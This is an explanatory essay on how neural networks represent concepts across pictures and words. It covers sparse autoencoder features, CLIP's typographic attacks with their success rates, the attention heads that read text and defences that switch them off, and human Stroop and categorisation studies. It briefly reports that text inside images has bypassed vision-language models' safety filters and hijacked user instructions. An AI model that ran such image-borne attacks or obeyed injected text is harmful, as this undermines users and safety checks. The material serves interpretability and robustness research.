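A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for finding such combinations. It rests on the hypotheses that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activity, and that it can hold more concepts than it has neurons because the directions only need to be nearly at right angles to each other. The activity at any moment then combines a few of these directions, as a piano chord combines a few of the 88 keys. Someone who knows the piano can tell which keys produced the chord, but the autoencoder also has to learn what the directions are, because nobody knows them in advance.

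Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic that also accepts pictures. If x is the model's activity at one point in a text, the autoencoder first computes a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights that determines what the feature responds to, and cᵢ is a constant that acts as a threshold. The feature stays at zero unless x matches eᵢ well enough. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activity by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant b:

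x̂ = b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Training reduces both the difference between x and x̂ and the total strength of the active features. The penalty on strength makes the autoencoder sparse because it favors explaining each activity with few features.

The researchers trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for each piece of text, and the rebuilt activity captured at least 65% of the variation in the original. In the largest, about 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million pieces of text, leaving about 12 million in use.

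One of these features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest responses are almost all to mentions of the bridge, and it also responds to pictures of it. This is surprising because the researchers trained the autoencoder on text alone. If they had trained it on pictures too, it might have combined pictures and text to save space. Since they did not, the link between the two must already be in the language model.

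To check selectivity, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, read about 1,000 pieces of text that activated the feature and rate from 0 to 3 how well each fitted the description "Golden Gate Bridge". Text that activated the feature strongly fitted very well, and text that activated it weakly fitted less well. The 2026 edition of *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that the feature also appears to respond weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. Weak activity could reflect low confidence that the bridge is the subject, it could mark related ideas, or the autoencoder could be separating the features badly. There is no comparable score for pictures.

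Invariance was harder to measure because that requires an unbiased collection of texts and pictures about the bridge. As a basic check, the researchers used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek. In every example they show, the Golden Gate feature was the most active feature on average. Unlike CLIP's neurons, it isn't tied to one alphabet, although typed text is easier for a model to read than letters in a picture. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge, which is good evidence that the model uses the feature.

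Anthropic's announcement of a public demonstration, *Golden Gate Claude*, calls the feature "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge". A critic disagrees in the online post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, because most of the time when the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The researchers answer that the strongest activity affects the model's behaviour most. These points are compatible, because the feature is selective when it is strongly active, but its activity is usually weak.

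### One direction or two?

A feature can respond to both a picture and a word without representing them in the same way. It becomes active whenever an input matches its weights well enough, so it could respond to a picture whose direction only partly agrees with the word's.

*Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely the directions for the same concept agree between pictures and captions. The researchers used four CLIP-type models and a set of captioned photographs. For each model, they trained one autoencoder on the picture vectors and another on the caption vectors, so that neither could influence the other. They then looked for pairs of features, one from each autoencoder, whose activity was highly correlated across photographs and their captions, which suggests that both features stand for the same concept. For each pair, they measured the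 cosine distance between the two directions, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. This distance is 0 for identical directions and 1 for directions at right angles.

In CLIP, a picture feature for baseball and a caption feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine distance of 0.42, which puts their directions about 55 degrees apart. A pair for policemen had a distance of 0.50, or 60 degrees. Across all four models, pairs with a higher correlation tended to be closer, but even those with a correlation of 0.8 or more did not cluster near a distance of zero.

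CLIP's training never requires the vectors for a picture and its caption to point in the same direction. Models of this type are known to place pictures and texts in separate regions of the shared space. Lee and colleagues show mathematically that, given this separation, the same concept has different directions for pictures and for texts.

It also explains why an autoencoder trained on both pictures and text often learns two features for one concept. Suppose a concept has a picture direction and a text direction, both of length 1, with cosine ρ. If the autoencoder uses a single feature for both, the best direction lies halfway between them, and its cosine with each is √((1 + ρ)/2). The shared feature therefore loses (1 − ρ)/2 of the squared strength of the activity, which is 21% for the baseball pair, where ρ = 0.58. Two separate features lose nothing. An autoencoder with enough features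 will therefore learn two, and one with too few will merge directions that lie close together, whether or not they belong to the same concept.

The researchers also described each photograph and caption only by its active features and tried to find the right caption for each photograph. With one autoencoder for both pictures and text, the right caption ranked first in 6.1% of cases. With separate autoencoders it never did, because features with the same number in the two autoencoders were unrelated. When the researchers renumbered the caption features so that each had the same number as its best-correlated picture feature, the right caption ranked first in 16.0% of cases. Their method also classified 25.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A shared autoencoder with an extra penalty that forces picture and text together did slightly better, at 26.6%, but reconstructed the activity less accurately.

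CLIP would pass the test for baseball if we treated its picture feature and its caption feature as a pair, but neither would pass alone. Even the pair may not share a concept. Correlation also picks up things that merely occur together, so the picture feature might respond to a baseball field and the caption feature to the game, in which case their directions should differ. This is less likely for highly correlated pairs, but still possible.

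Some researchers now train matching features to respond alike to pictures and text. *SAVERA* (2026), a method for connecting a vision model to a language model, does this with one encoder shared by both. This may well be useful, but similar responses produced by this training are weak evidence of what the original models had learned.

### Features in models that converse about pictures

CLIP only scores how well a picture matches a sentence. Newer vision-language models feed the picture into a language model, which can then answer questions about it. Liao, Yang and Wei studied one of these, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026). The same layers of this model process pieces of pictures and pieces of text, and they trained autoencoders on both at four depths.

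For each feature, the researchers collected the parts of pictures and the parts of captions that activated it most. One model described each picture part in words, and another summarised the picture parts and the caption parts separately and judged whether the two summaries matched. They did this for an ordinary autoencoder and for a "structured" one of their own design. Training the structured one first groups parts of a picture that belong together, then discourages a feature from spreading over several groups.

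| Layer | Ordinary: responds to picture and text | Of these, same meaning | Structured: responds to picture and text | Of these, same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 29% | 72% | 34% |
| 10 | 77% | 33% | 48% | 37% |
| 15 | 68% | 32% | 40% | 35% |
| 20 | 66% | 31% | 55% | 32% |

Most features respond to both pictures and text, but in about two thirds of those, the pictures and the text don't share a meaning. For example, one feature of the structured autoencoder responds to pug dogs in pictures and to the word "umpire" in text. Counting every feature that responds to both would therefore overestimate the number that pass the test by a factor of about three.

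Among features that respond to both, the structured method raises the share with a consistent meaning at every layer, which the authors present as an improvement. But it also leaves fewer features that respond to both. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all the features that could be described that respond to both with a consistent meaning. This share is 20% to 25% in the ordinary autoencoder. In the structured one it is 24% at layer 5, but only 14% to 18% in the other three layers. So the method makes features of this kind more consistent, but mostly doesn't yield a larger share of consistent ones overall.

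These numbers depend on the model that does the judging. For one feature, the pictures were described as a "tall ornate clock tower with pointed spire" and the text as "Big Ben". Anyone who knows London would say that these agree, but a strict comparison of the two descriptions might not. In a simpler procedure, a single model looked at all the pictures for this feature at once and found nothing in common between them. Some of the mismatches may therefore be failures of description, although it's hard to see how better descriptions could resolve others, such as a pug paired with an umpire.

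A vision-language model can link pictures and words even if its language model and image encoder were trained separately. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2023) examined a system that combined a language model trained only on text with an image encoder trained only on pictures. Only the single layer connecting them had learned from captioned pictures, which taught it to pass information from one to the other.

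The translation from picture to word happens after the connecting layer, deeper inside the language model, in neurons that are active for certain kinds of picture and make related words more likely. One of them responds to horses and promotes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies". The connecting layer's own output does not match words that describe the picture. The researchers looked up the words nearest to that output and scored how well they fitted the picture. The average score was 19.17, against 19.22 for random output and 23.62 for the captions that the system went on to write.

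To test whether these neurons matter, the researchers switched off the 6,400 that contributed most to the main noun of a caption, about 1.4% of the neurons of this kind in the model. The probability of the noun fell by 80% on average, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. This is stronger evidence that the model uses these neurons than recordings could provide, but it concerns thousands of neurons at a time. The experiments also looked only at which words came out when pictures went in. They did not check whether the horse neuron responds when the model reads the word "horse", which is the link the test requires.

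In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) traced how features influence one another all the way from picture to answer, and checked the results by changing the features' activity. They report that visual and semantic concepts combine step by step through the layers. If so, whether we find a feature that responds alike to picture and word will depend on the layer we examine.

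### Drawings made of text

A drawing can also consist of typed characters. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, tested several of Anthropic's Claude models on faces made of keyboard symbols and on drawings in SVG, a format that describes a picture in code, for example as a black circle with a given size and position. After removing every comment that might have named the parts, they found a single feature that responded to the eyes in both kinds of drawing and to sentences about eyes in several languages.

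This result shows that the feature isn't tied to particular words, because neither a circle in code nor an "@" sign in a face typed in keyboard characters contains the word "eye" or anything like it. But the model received every version as text, so the result doesn't show that the feature would respond to a photograph of an eye.

Changing the features' activity changed what the model drew. When asked for a drawing similar to a smiling face, the model drew a frown if the researchers turned down a feature linked to saying "smile", and a straight mouth at a medium setting. Turning up a "cat" feature added ears and whiskers. The researchers ask readers to treat these results as preliminary, like a few minutes of discussion at a lab meeting, and they give examples rather than counts.

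The eye feature's response also depends on what surrounds the symbol. An "@" by itself does not activate the feature, but it does once a few preceding lines have begun to outline a head. A black circle in code activates it only if a larger circle for the face comes first, and when the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the face, the response disappeared.

The surroundings can also make a feature respond to the wrong thing. In a drawing of a dog, a feature for mouths responded most strongly to part of the dog's muzzle. When the researchers moved the code for the mouth and the tail away from the code for the eyes, the feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar instead. They left open whether this was because a rounded red shape looks like a mouth or because the collar was now closest to the eyes.

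## What happens in a network when the picture and the word disagree?

Two units can do equally well on isolated trials but respond in opposite ways to an object with the wrong label. The example below uses invented numbers to show how.

### Detectors that only conflict trials can tell apart

Suppose part of a network scores, from 0 to 1, how strongly the shapes in a picture suggest a spider, and separately how strongly the writing in it does. Three detectors use these scores differently. Detector A outputs the higher score. Detector B outputs the shape score whenever an object is visible, and the word score only when the picture contains only writing. Detector C outputs the word score whenever there is any writing, and the shape score otherwise.

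| Item | Shape | Word | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a spider | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Drawing of a spider | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| The word "spider" | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Plain apple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Apple labelled "spider" | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Spider labelled "apple" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the isolated trials (the first four rows), all three detectors respond strongly to the photograph, the drawing and the word, and not at all to the plain apple. Each therefore has an area under the curve of 1.0, meaning that the spider item draws a stronger response than the other item in every comparison.

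Adding the apple labelled "spider" as a non-spider makes six comparisons. Detector A gets the three against the plain apple right. Against the labelled apple it ties twice and loses once, because the drawing scores only 0.8. If a tie counts as half, A scores 4 out of 6, or 0.67. C also falls to 0.67, while B stays at 1.0. Also adding a spider labelled "apple" separates A, at 0.69, from C, at 0.56, because A still responds to the spider and C doesn't.

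The bare word and the labelled apple both score 0 for shape and 0.9 for word. A detector that receives only these two numbers has to treat both items alike, so it will either miss the word or accept the apple. B avoids this problem because it also uses a third fact, whether an object is present. A network that responds to bare words and also gets conflict trials right must therefore compute something like that third fact and use it to reduce the word's influence when an object is present.

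The scores also depend on our counting the labelled apple as a non-spider, which means that shape decides the category. If the task were to sort things by their labels, the apple would count as a spider, and B would miss it.

### The attacks of 2021

CLIP turned out to be much closer to A than to B. According to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. When the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify pictures, he suggested testing whether misleading text could fool it. The team called this a *typographic attack*.

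CLIP chose "iPod" with near certainty for the apple labelled "iPod", according to a summary by the DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah in his Alignment Newsletter. For a picture of a meerkat with "iPod" written across it eight times, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. For a picture of a chihuahua, its top answer was "Chihuahua" at 17.5%, ahead of several other small dogs. With "pizza" written across the same picture, CLIP gave "pizza" 83.7% and "Chihuahua" 1.5%.

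To find out how often this works, Goh and colleagues added text to 1,000 ImageNet photographs in a fixed layout. They counted a success only if the text changed the network's top answer to the text's category. Without added text, the network classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

| Category the text pointed to | Added text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | "trash" | 7.6% | 95.4% |
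| Great white shark | "shark" | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | "meow" | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | dollar signs | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The success rates vary widely even though the text covers about the same share of the picture each time. The most successful attacks the researchers found reached 97%.

The researchers found some of the words by looking for neurons that were sensitive to particular text. The neuron that responds to waste containers also responds to necklaces and to the words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". The neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price" and "cheap". A neuron's responses to isolated pictures and words therefore helped the researchers predict which mistakes the whole model would make. In OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, the post that announced the findings, they trace the problem to the same generalising that makes the neurons useful. If a neuron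 responds alike to a thing and its symbol, the symbol can stand in for the thing. The success rates do not show how much of the effect depends on any one neuron, because a written word excites many neurons at once.

Goh and colleagues also gave CLIP a version of the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. People are slower and make more mistakes on such words. CLIP takes the same time over every picture, so it can't slow down for the hard ones, and it made errors at a very high rate.

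### How often the word wins

The 2021 tests repeated the misleading word several times in each picture. Later tests mostly used photographs of ordinary objects with a single misleading note attached, and there the models' answers are split more evenly between the object and the word. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, tested five versions of CLIP of different sizes. They used three existing collections of pictures with misleading text and made a fourth by having an image-editing model add realistic writing to ImageNet photographs. For each collection they measured how often a model named the object and how often it named the written word.

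On average, the five models chose the object in 51% to 58% of the pictures, depending on the collection, and the written word in 34% to 48%. The object was the more common answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and collection, so CLIP doesn't simply follow the text, as detector C would. But when it got the object wrong, it answered with the written word in about 80% to 98% of cases. A model that couldn't make out the picture would instead scatter its wrong answers over many categories.

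Larger models were no better at naming the pictured object when the written word disagreed with it. On the collection where the word most often overrode the picture, the smallest model named the object in 52% of the pictures and the largest in 48%.

### Where the network reads

When CLIP labels a picture by the word written on it instead of the object shown, it may have failed to recognise the object because of the writing, or it may have recognised the object but given more weight to the word. Telling these apart requires looking inside the network.

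In 2022, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau gave the first evidence that CLIP's information about what a picture shows can be separated from its information about the words written in it. They did this with a learned projection matrix, a rule that keeps some directions of a picture's arrow and discards others. Their method works on CLIP's output, so it does not show which parts of the network process the written words.

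In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for those parts. The versions of CLIP they studied divide a picture into a grid of patches and keep a list of numbers for each patch, plus one more list called the *class token*. The class token collects information from the patches layer by layer, and CLIP makes the picture's arrow from it. Each layer has several *attention heads* that do this collecting. A head assigns a weight to every patch and to the class token itself, with the weights adding up to 1, and then copies information into the class token in proportion to the weights.

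The researchers took photographs from 100 ImageNet categories and wrote the name of a wrong category at a random place on each. At every layer they trained two *probes*, simple classifiers that read the class token, one to identify the object and the other to identify the written category. The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The text probe did badly in the early layers, then improved abruptly in the second half of the network, and by the final layer it was right more than 99% of the time in every model they tested.

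To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues wrote text along the bottom edge of 10,000 photographs and gave each head a score:

score = (weight on patches with text) / (weight on all patches)

Suppose a head puts 0.5 of its weight on the class token, 0.3 on the patches with text and 0.2 on all the others. Its score for that picture is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 0.6, although the text fills only a small part of the picture. Most heads showed no preference for the text. A few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the average, and the text probe began to improve only after the layers that contain them.

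In the smallest model, the head with the highest score puts more weight on the patches when a picture contains writing and more on the class token when it doesn't. Some photographs without added text also gave it a high reading, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright notices in them. The head seems to detect any writing in a picture, including writing that wasn't put there to mislead.

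### Switching the reading heads off

A high score shows where a head attends. To test whether the high-scoring heads also cause the wrong answers, the researchers set each head's contribution to the class token to zero. They started with the highest-scoring head and worked down, keeping a head switched off if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary pictures had dropped by a full percentage point or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. They switched off at most 10.1% of the heads in any model.

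| Model, smallest to largest | Misleading text, all heads on | Misleading text, reading heads off | Ordinary pictures, reading heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9% | 66.8% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 51.9% | 72.2% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 54.1% | 75.3% | 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 46.7% | 68.8% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9% | 78.6% | 84.7% |

Accuracy on the pictures with misleading text rose by 17 to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than one point. The increase recovered roughly 60% to 75% of the accuracy lost when the text was added. Some of the remaining loss may be due to the text hiding part of the picture rather than to the network reading the words.

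Switching off the heads also helped with text that the researchers had not used to choose them. On photographs of real objects with misleading text, the gains ranged from 9 to 31 points. In a separate experiment, the researchers left the heads on but made them put a fixed share of their weight on the class token, which leaves less for the patches. The larger this share, the less often the written word determined the network's answer. This is good evidence that the heads carry the word's influence, because the effect grew with the size of the intervention.

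Removing the label's influence late in the network can restore CLIP's recognition of a labelled apple, which would not be possible if the label had stopped CLIP from recognising the apple in the first place. In many of these pictures, information about the object had already reached the class token, but the information about the word outweighed it.

A version of CLIP that diagnoses skin lesions from photographs has the same weakness. Misleading text lowered its accuracy by up to 22 points, and switching off the reading heads restored up to 19. Switching them off also improved the diagnosis of ordinary photographs in three of the four collections that Hufe and colleagues tried.

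### Finding the heads without labels

Hufe and colleagues needed labelled pictures to decide which heads to switch off. Two methods from 2026 look for the heads in other ways.

The method from the study that measured how often the word wins starts from random directions in the activity of each head. For a given direction, let Aⱼ be the weight that the head puts on patch j, Vⱼ how strongly that patch carries the direction, and F the weighted average of V over all the patches. The quantity

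Aⱼ · (Vⱼ − F)

shows how much the head's output along this direction would grow if the head attended to patch j a little more. It is large for a patch that the head already attends to and that carries more of the direction than average. The researchers add text to unlabelled photographs, compare the average of the positive values on the patches with text and on the rest, and so get a number between 0 and 1 for each head. A value of 0.5 means that text patches matter no more than others.

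Liu and colleagues apply this to the last fifth of the layers, which takes less than a minute per model. Switching off the heads that stood out raised average accuracy on the four collections from 51–58% to 72–79%. In one of the larger models, switching off only four heads raised accuracy on one collection from 53.4% to 66.5%.

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the same group's other method. It trains a relative of the sparse autoencoder on each head's output separately, then checks whether the pictures that activate a feature resemble one another in CLIP's own space. In some heads, features respond to pictures that clearly belong together, such as Siamese cats, while in others they respond to pictures that share only similar lettering, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". The researchers treat the second kind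 as reading heads. Switching them off raised average accuracy on one collection from 45.6% to 82.4%, and on the other three by 15 to 18 points.

Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point on average and by 2.9 points in the largest model. To reduce this loss, the researchers tried suppressing a head only when its output rose above its normal level for pictures without text. The average loss fell to 0.2 points, and the 82.4% fell to 76.8%.

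The lettering features suggest how one unit can come to respond to both a picture and a word. A feature that groups "Tamron" with "Tabor" responds to spelling, so the reading heads seem to supply something closer to letters than to meanings. Information about the object builds up separately. If a later unit responds to both, its similar responses to pictures and words have two causes, and researchers can remove one without the other. This explanation may not cover the spider neuron, which Goh and colleagues found in an older CLIP design that lacks attention heads of this kind in most of its layers. None of these studies traced both routes into a single neuron.

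### Do the defences make CLIP more like detector B?

These methods make CLIP better at naming objects that carry misleading labels, but they block the word whether or not it should count. Switching off the reading heads for every picture turns detector A into something like a fourth detector, which uses only shape. That detector would do well on the labelled apple but would not respond to the bare word "spider", so it would no longer pass the original test. Hufe and colleagues call their altered models "dyslexic" for this reason, and recommend them where the danger from misleading text outweighs the value of reading.

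The selective version acts only on some pictures, which makes it seem closer to detector B, but it selects them by how strongly the reading heads respond. Those heads presumably respond strongly to a picture that contains only a word, and detector B uses the word in that case. A method that imitated B would have to suppress the reading heads only when an object is visible.

The defences also create a problem for anyone who labels units. A unit might respond to both photographs of spiders and the word "spider" before the change, but only to photographs afterwards, even though nobody has altered the unit itself. Its responses depend on which earlier parts of the network are working.

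### Models that answer questions about pictures

Vision-language models could do better than CLIP, because a user can ask them about the object and tell them to ignore the writing. RIO-Bench tests this with multiple-choice questions about pictures that contain misleading text, which the model must ignore to answer correctly.

In the concept-localization study, Liu and colleagues tested seven openly available models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma3 families on these questions, and the models answered between 44% and 70% correctly. Larger models were not reliably better. The InternVL model with 14 billion parameters scored 53%, while the one with 8 billion scored 58%, and the largest Qwen model scored lower than a smaller one.

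These low scores show that the questions are hard for such models, but not how much the misleading text lowers the scores, because a model can also get a question wrong for reasons unrelated to the label. Comparing each question with and without the misleading words would measure that effect. The models tested had 4 to 30 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems.

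Switching off the reading heads helped CLIP a lot, but it raised these models' average scores by at most 1.7 points, and by almost nothing in the InternVL models. Hufe and colleagues had warned of something similar. Their method protects only the class token, and many vision-language models instead use the lists for the individual patches, which still carry the writing. Another reason may be that the language model does some of the reading itself. If so, the image encoder leaves the conflict between picture and word unresolved, and the language model is the part to study.

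Misleading text can do more than make a model misname what a picture shows. Hufe and colleagues cite studies in which text in a picture bypassed a vision-language model's safety filters or replaced the user's instructions with someone else's. In those cases the model treats writing in the scene as if it came from the user, which is another mistake about what a cue is evidence of.

### Did CLIP make a mistake?

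CLIP may have learned to read text in images because its training rewards it. If people often repeat the visible text in their captions, a model that reads the text will find the right caption more often. Goh and colleagues report that an earlier version of the model, trained to write captions word by word instead of matching them to images, had similar features. The reading therefore probably comes from learning from captions in general and doesn't require the contrastive method.

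A short calculation shows what the training asks for. Suppose that a picture I comes with n captions T₁ to Tₙ, one of them its own and the others random. If caption k is the true one, the probability of this particular set is p(Tₖ | I), the probability of that caption given the picture, multiplied by the ordinary probability p(Tⱼ) of each of the others. Dividing by the product of all the ordinary probabilities, which is the same whichever caption is true, leaves a ratio:

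rₖ = p(Tₖ | I) / p(Tₖ)

The best possible guess therefore gives caption k the probability

P(k) = rₖ / (r₁ + … + rₙ)

This has the same form as CLIP's own formula, so training pushes each caption's score towards being proportional to rₖ. The ratio measures how much more likely a caption becomes once we see the picture. It depends on the object in the picture only through the object's effect on the caption.

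Invented numbers can again illustrate the case of the labelled apple. If half of all people who posted such a picture would write "iPod" in the caption, and "iPod" appears in one caption in 10,000 overall, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.0001, or 5,000. Few people write "Granny Smith" even under a picture of one. If 2% would do so here, and the name appears in one caption in 100,000 overall, the ratio is 0.02 / 0.00001, or 2,000. If these are the only two options, a perfect caption matcher gives "iPod" a probability of 71%. That is the correct probability for the caption, but anyone who reads "iPod" as the name of the object will be wrong.

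Correct text in a picture can help CLIP classify it. Rohin Shah reports that Stanislav Fort added a handwritten sticker with the correct category to every picture in the test set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. This result fits the caption explanation, but it would also fit any other explanation of why CLIP relies on text. The caption explanation depends on how often captions in the training data repeat the words in their pictures, which Fort's experiment doesn't measure.

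Fort also found that CLIP's answer usually depended on the last change made to the image rather than on a fixed ranking of cues. Pixel changes too small for people to notice could switch the answer even when a correct sticker was present. Adding a new sticker switched it back, and further pixel changes switched it again.

### Likely captions or objects?

If the caption explanation is right, CLIP may represent likely captions rather than objects. A unit that responds to spiders and to the word "spider" would then stand for something like "the caption will mention spiders", and its response to the labelled apple would be correct.

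Shah objects to saying that CLIP "thinks it is looking at an iPod" in the apple case, because the test has it complete a caption using one name from a fixed list. CLIP might register an apple with a piece of paper on it but be unable to express this because the list has no such option. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that better descriptions largely remove the problem and pointed to demonstrations. Shah accepted these as showing that CLIP does "know" it is looking at an apple with a piece of paper on it.

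The 2021 measurements suggest that the list of captions is not the only cause of the mistake. Goh and colleagues fitted the classifiers behind the success rates in the table above directly to CLIP's image activity, without captions, and the word "trash" still made them label 95.4% of the photographs as waste containers. However, these classifiers learned from ordinary photographs, in which the writing rarely contradicts the object, so they may have learned to rely on neurons that respond to both. In that case, the mistake would come partly from the classifiers.

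Hufe and colleagues avoid this problem by training their probes on pictures in which the object and the word disagreed. The text probe identified the word almost perfectly, and the object probe became steadily more accurate through the layers of the same network. CLIP's activity therefore holds information about both, which a simple classifier can separate if it was trained on such conflicts. The probes alone don't show that CLIP uses this information. But when the reading heads were turned off, CLIP's own caption matching named the object far more often, with the same list of captions. This shows that CLIP can use its information about the object, and does so when the word interferes less.

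So the contrast between captions and objects is too sharp. Most captions are about the things in the picture, and recognising those things is one of the best ways to predict what people will write, so a network trained on captions has good reason to represent objects. The caption explanation does account for how CLIP weighs words against shapes, because training rewards it for letting a word override a shape whenever the word predicts the caption better, whatever the object is.

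A further test could check whether CLIP distinguishes the fruit from the writing in the picture of the labelled apple. Suppose we add the description "an apple with a label reading iPod" to the list, and it wins. CLIP might be making that distinction, but a model that merely registers both "apple" and "iPod" would also score this description above any that mentions only one. The list should therefore also include "an iPod with a label reading apple", which mentions the same two things with their roles exchanged. We could conclude that CLIP tracks which is the object and which is the label only if it scored the first description clearly higher than the second.

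## How do people decide which cue to trust?

Since the 1930s, psychologists have also measured how people respond to words that contradict what they see. The best-known experiment is the original version of the colour-word task on which CLIP made many errors.

### Naming the ink

In *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, Stroop (1935) had 100 students name the colours on two kinds of sheet, each with 100 items. One kind showed solid coloured squares, and the other showed colour words in the wrong ink, such as "red" printed in blue, where the right answer was "blue". The students took an average of 63.3 seconds for the squares and 110.3 seconds for the words, which is 74% longer, or about half a second more per item.

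Students' final answers were almost all correct. They had to correct their mistakes as they went along, so Stroop counted only the errors they left. On the conflicting words, 59% of the students left errors, averaging 2.6 each in 200 answers. On the squares, 32% left errors, averaging 1.2 each. Across the whole group, that is about 0.8% of answers for the words and 0.2% for the squares. The 110.3 seconds includes the time students spent correcting mistakes.

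Stroop also tested the reverse, asking 70 students to read the words aloud and ignore the ink color. They took only 2.3 seconds longer per 100 words than with black print, a difference too small to be reliable.

The words slowed the students down, so it seems that they read each word without meaning to. Psychologists call such reading automatic. The students still gave the colour of the ink, answering "blue" when the word "red" was printed in blue. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a review, describes later research that fits this explanation. Children who cannot yet read show little interference, and the interference grows as reading becomes automatic.

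The corrections are also evidence, because a student who says "red" and then changes it to "blue" still knows which cue the task is about. Overruling the word seems to get easier with practice. In a third experiment, students named the ink colour of conflicting words for eight days, and their times fell by about a third, although some of the gain may have come from naming colours faster in general.

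However, Stroop told his students which cue to use. His experiment shows that people can stick to a cue they know is right, but not how they work out which cue is right.

### Words printed on pictures

According to *The time course of picture-word interference*, a word printed inside the outline drawing of an object interferes with naming the object in much the same way. The pattern changes fundamentally when people have to name the object's category instead. How much the word interferes therefore depends on the task as well as on the word.

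The meaning of the word also matters. People name a picture of a dog more slowly when they hear "fox" than when they hear "nut". Both words are short, familiar and irrelevant to the task, so the extra delay must come from the meaning of "fox". *Writing words from pictures* describes this result, from a 1990 study by Schriefers and colleagues, and adds that the related word slowed people down when it started 150 milliseconds before the picture, but not when it started at the same time or 150 milliseconds later.

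On this evidence, people who see the apple labelled "iPod" will probably read the label whether they want to or not, may take slightly longer to name the fruit, and will still say "apple".

### When the name beats the looks

For many things, people rightly don't trust their eyes over words, because looks can be misleading. Whales look like fish, and fool's gold looks like gold. A general preference for sight over words therefore doesn't explain why people do well.

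Gelman and Markman (1986), in *Categories and induction in young children*, tested whether four-year-olds understand this. They showed each child 20 sets of three pictures. In one set, the experimenter called a tropical fish and a shark "fish" and a dolphin "dolphin", although the shark looked much more like the dolphin. The experimenter told the child that the tropical fish stays underwater to breathe and the dolphin pops above the water, then asked how the shark breathes.

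The children followed the name rather than the looks 68% of the time. Over a third did so on at least 15 of the 20 sets, and no child consistently went by looks. When the experimenter called the shark "dolphin" instead, so that name and looks agreed, children gave the matching answer 88% of the time. Children who saw only the shark, with no other information, were right 53% of the time, close to chance, so the others were not relying on what they already knew. Adults who took a harder version, with questions about the hearts of birds and bats, followed the name 86% of the time.

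The four-year-olds did not follow the name for every question. In another experiment, the researchers asked about properties that depend more on size or texture, such as whether the shark weighs 20 pounds like the tropical fish or 100 pounds like the dolphin. Children then followed the name only 49% of the time. Of the 20 children, four consistently went by looks, four consistently went by name, and the other 12 did not consistently follow either.

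Not everyone accepts that the children understood the names as category names. The psychologists Wei Deng and Vladimir Sloutsky argue that a young child treats a label as one more feature of a thing, like its colour, whereas an adult takes it to mark the category. The Association for Psychological Science's *To children (but not adults) a rose by any other name* illustrates the older view, on which adults and children alike will expect a scaly, limbless swimming creature to bark if someone calls it a dog. But when Deng and Sloutsky set a label against a very noticeable feature, children aged four and five relied on the feature.

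Gelman and Markman tried to rule out simple word-matching by using different words for the same kind, such as "rabbit" and "bunny". Children still followed the category 63% of the time. But they followed it nearly as often, 57% of the time, when they only had to choose a coloured dot for each picture, a task where the category is irrelevant. The evidence that adults treat names as a guide to hidden properties is therefore stronger than the evidence that four-year-olds do.

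In these experiments, the label was also something a person said while pointing at a picture. A child who believes the label is trusting a speaker who means to tell her what the thing is. Someone looking at a paper label stuck to an apple doesn't know who wrote it or why.

### Raccoons, skunks and umbrellas

In 1989, the psychologist Frank Keil asked more directly whether a thing can change its kind by changing its looks. He told children about a raccoon that someone altered step by step until it resembled a skunk. In the version retold by JoVE, a publisher of filmed experiments, the animal ended up black with a white stripe and had implanted glands that made it smell. The children had to say whether it was now a raccoon or a skunk. Keil told similar stories about artefacts (things people make).

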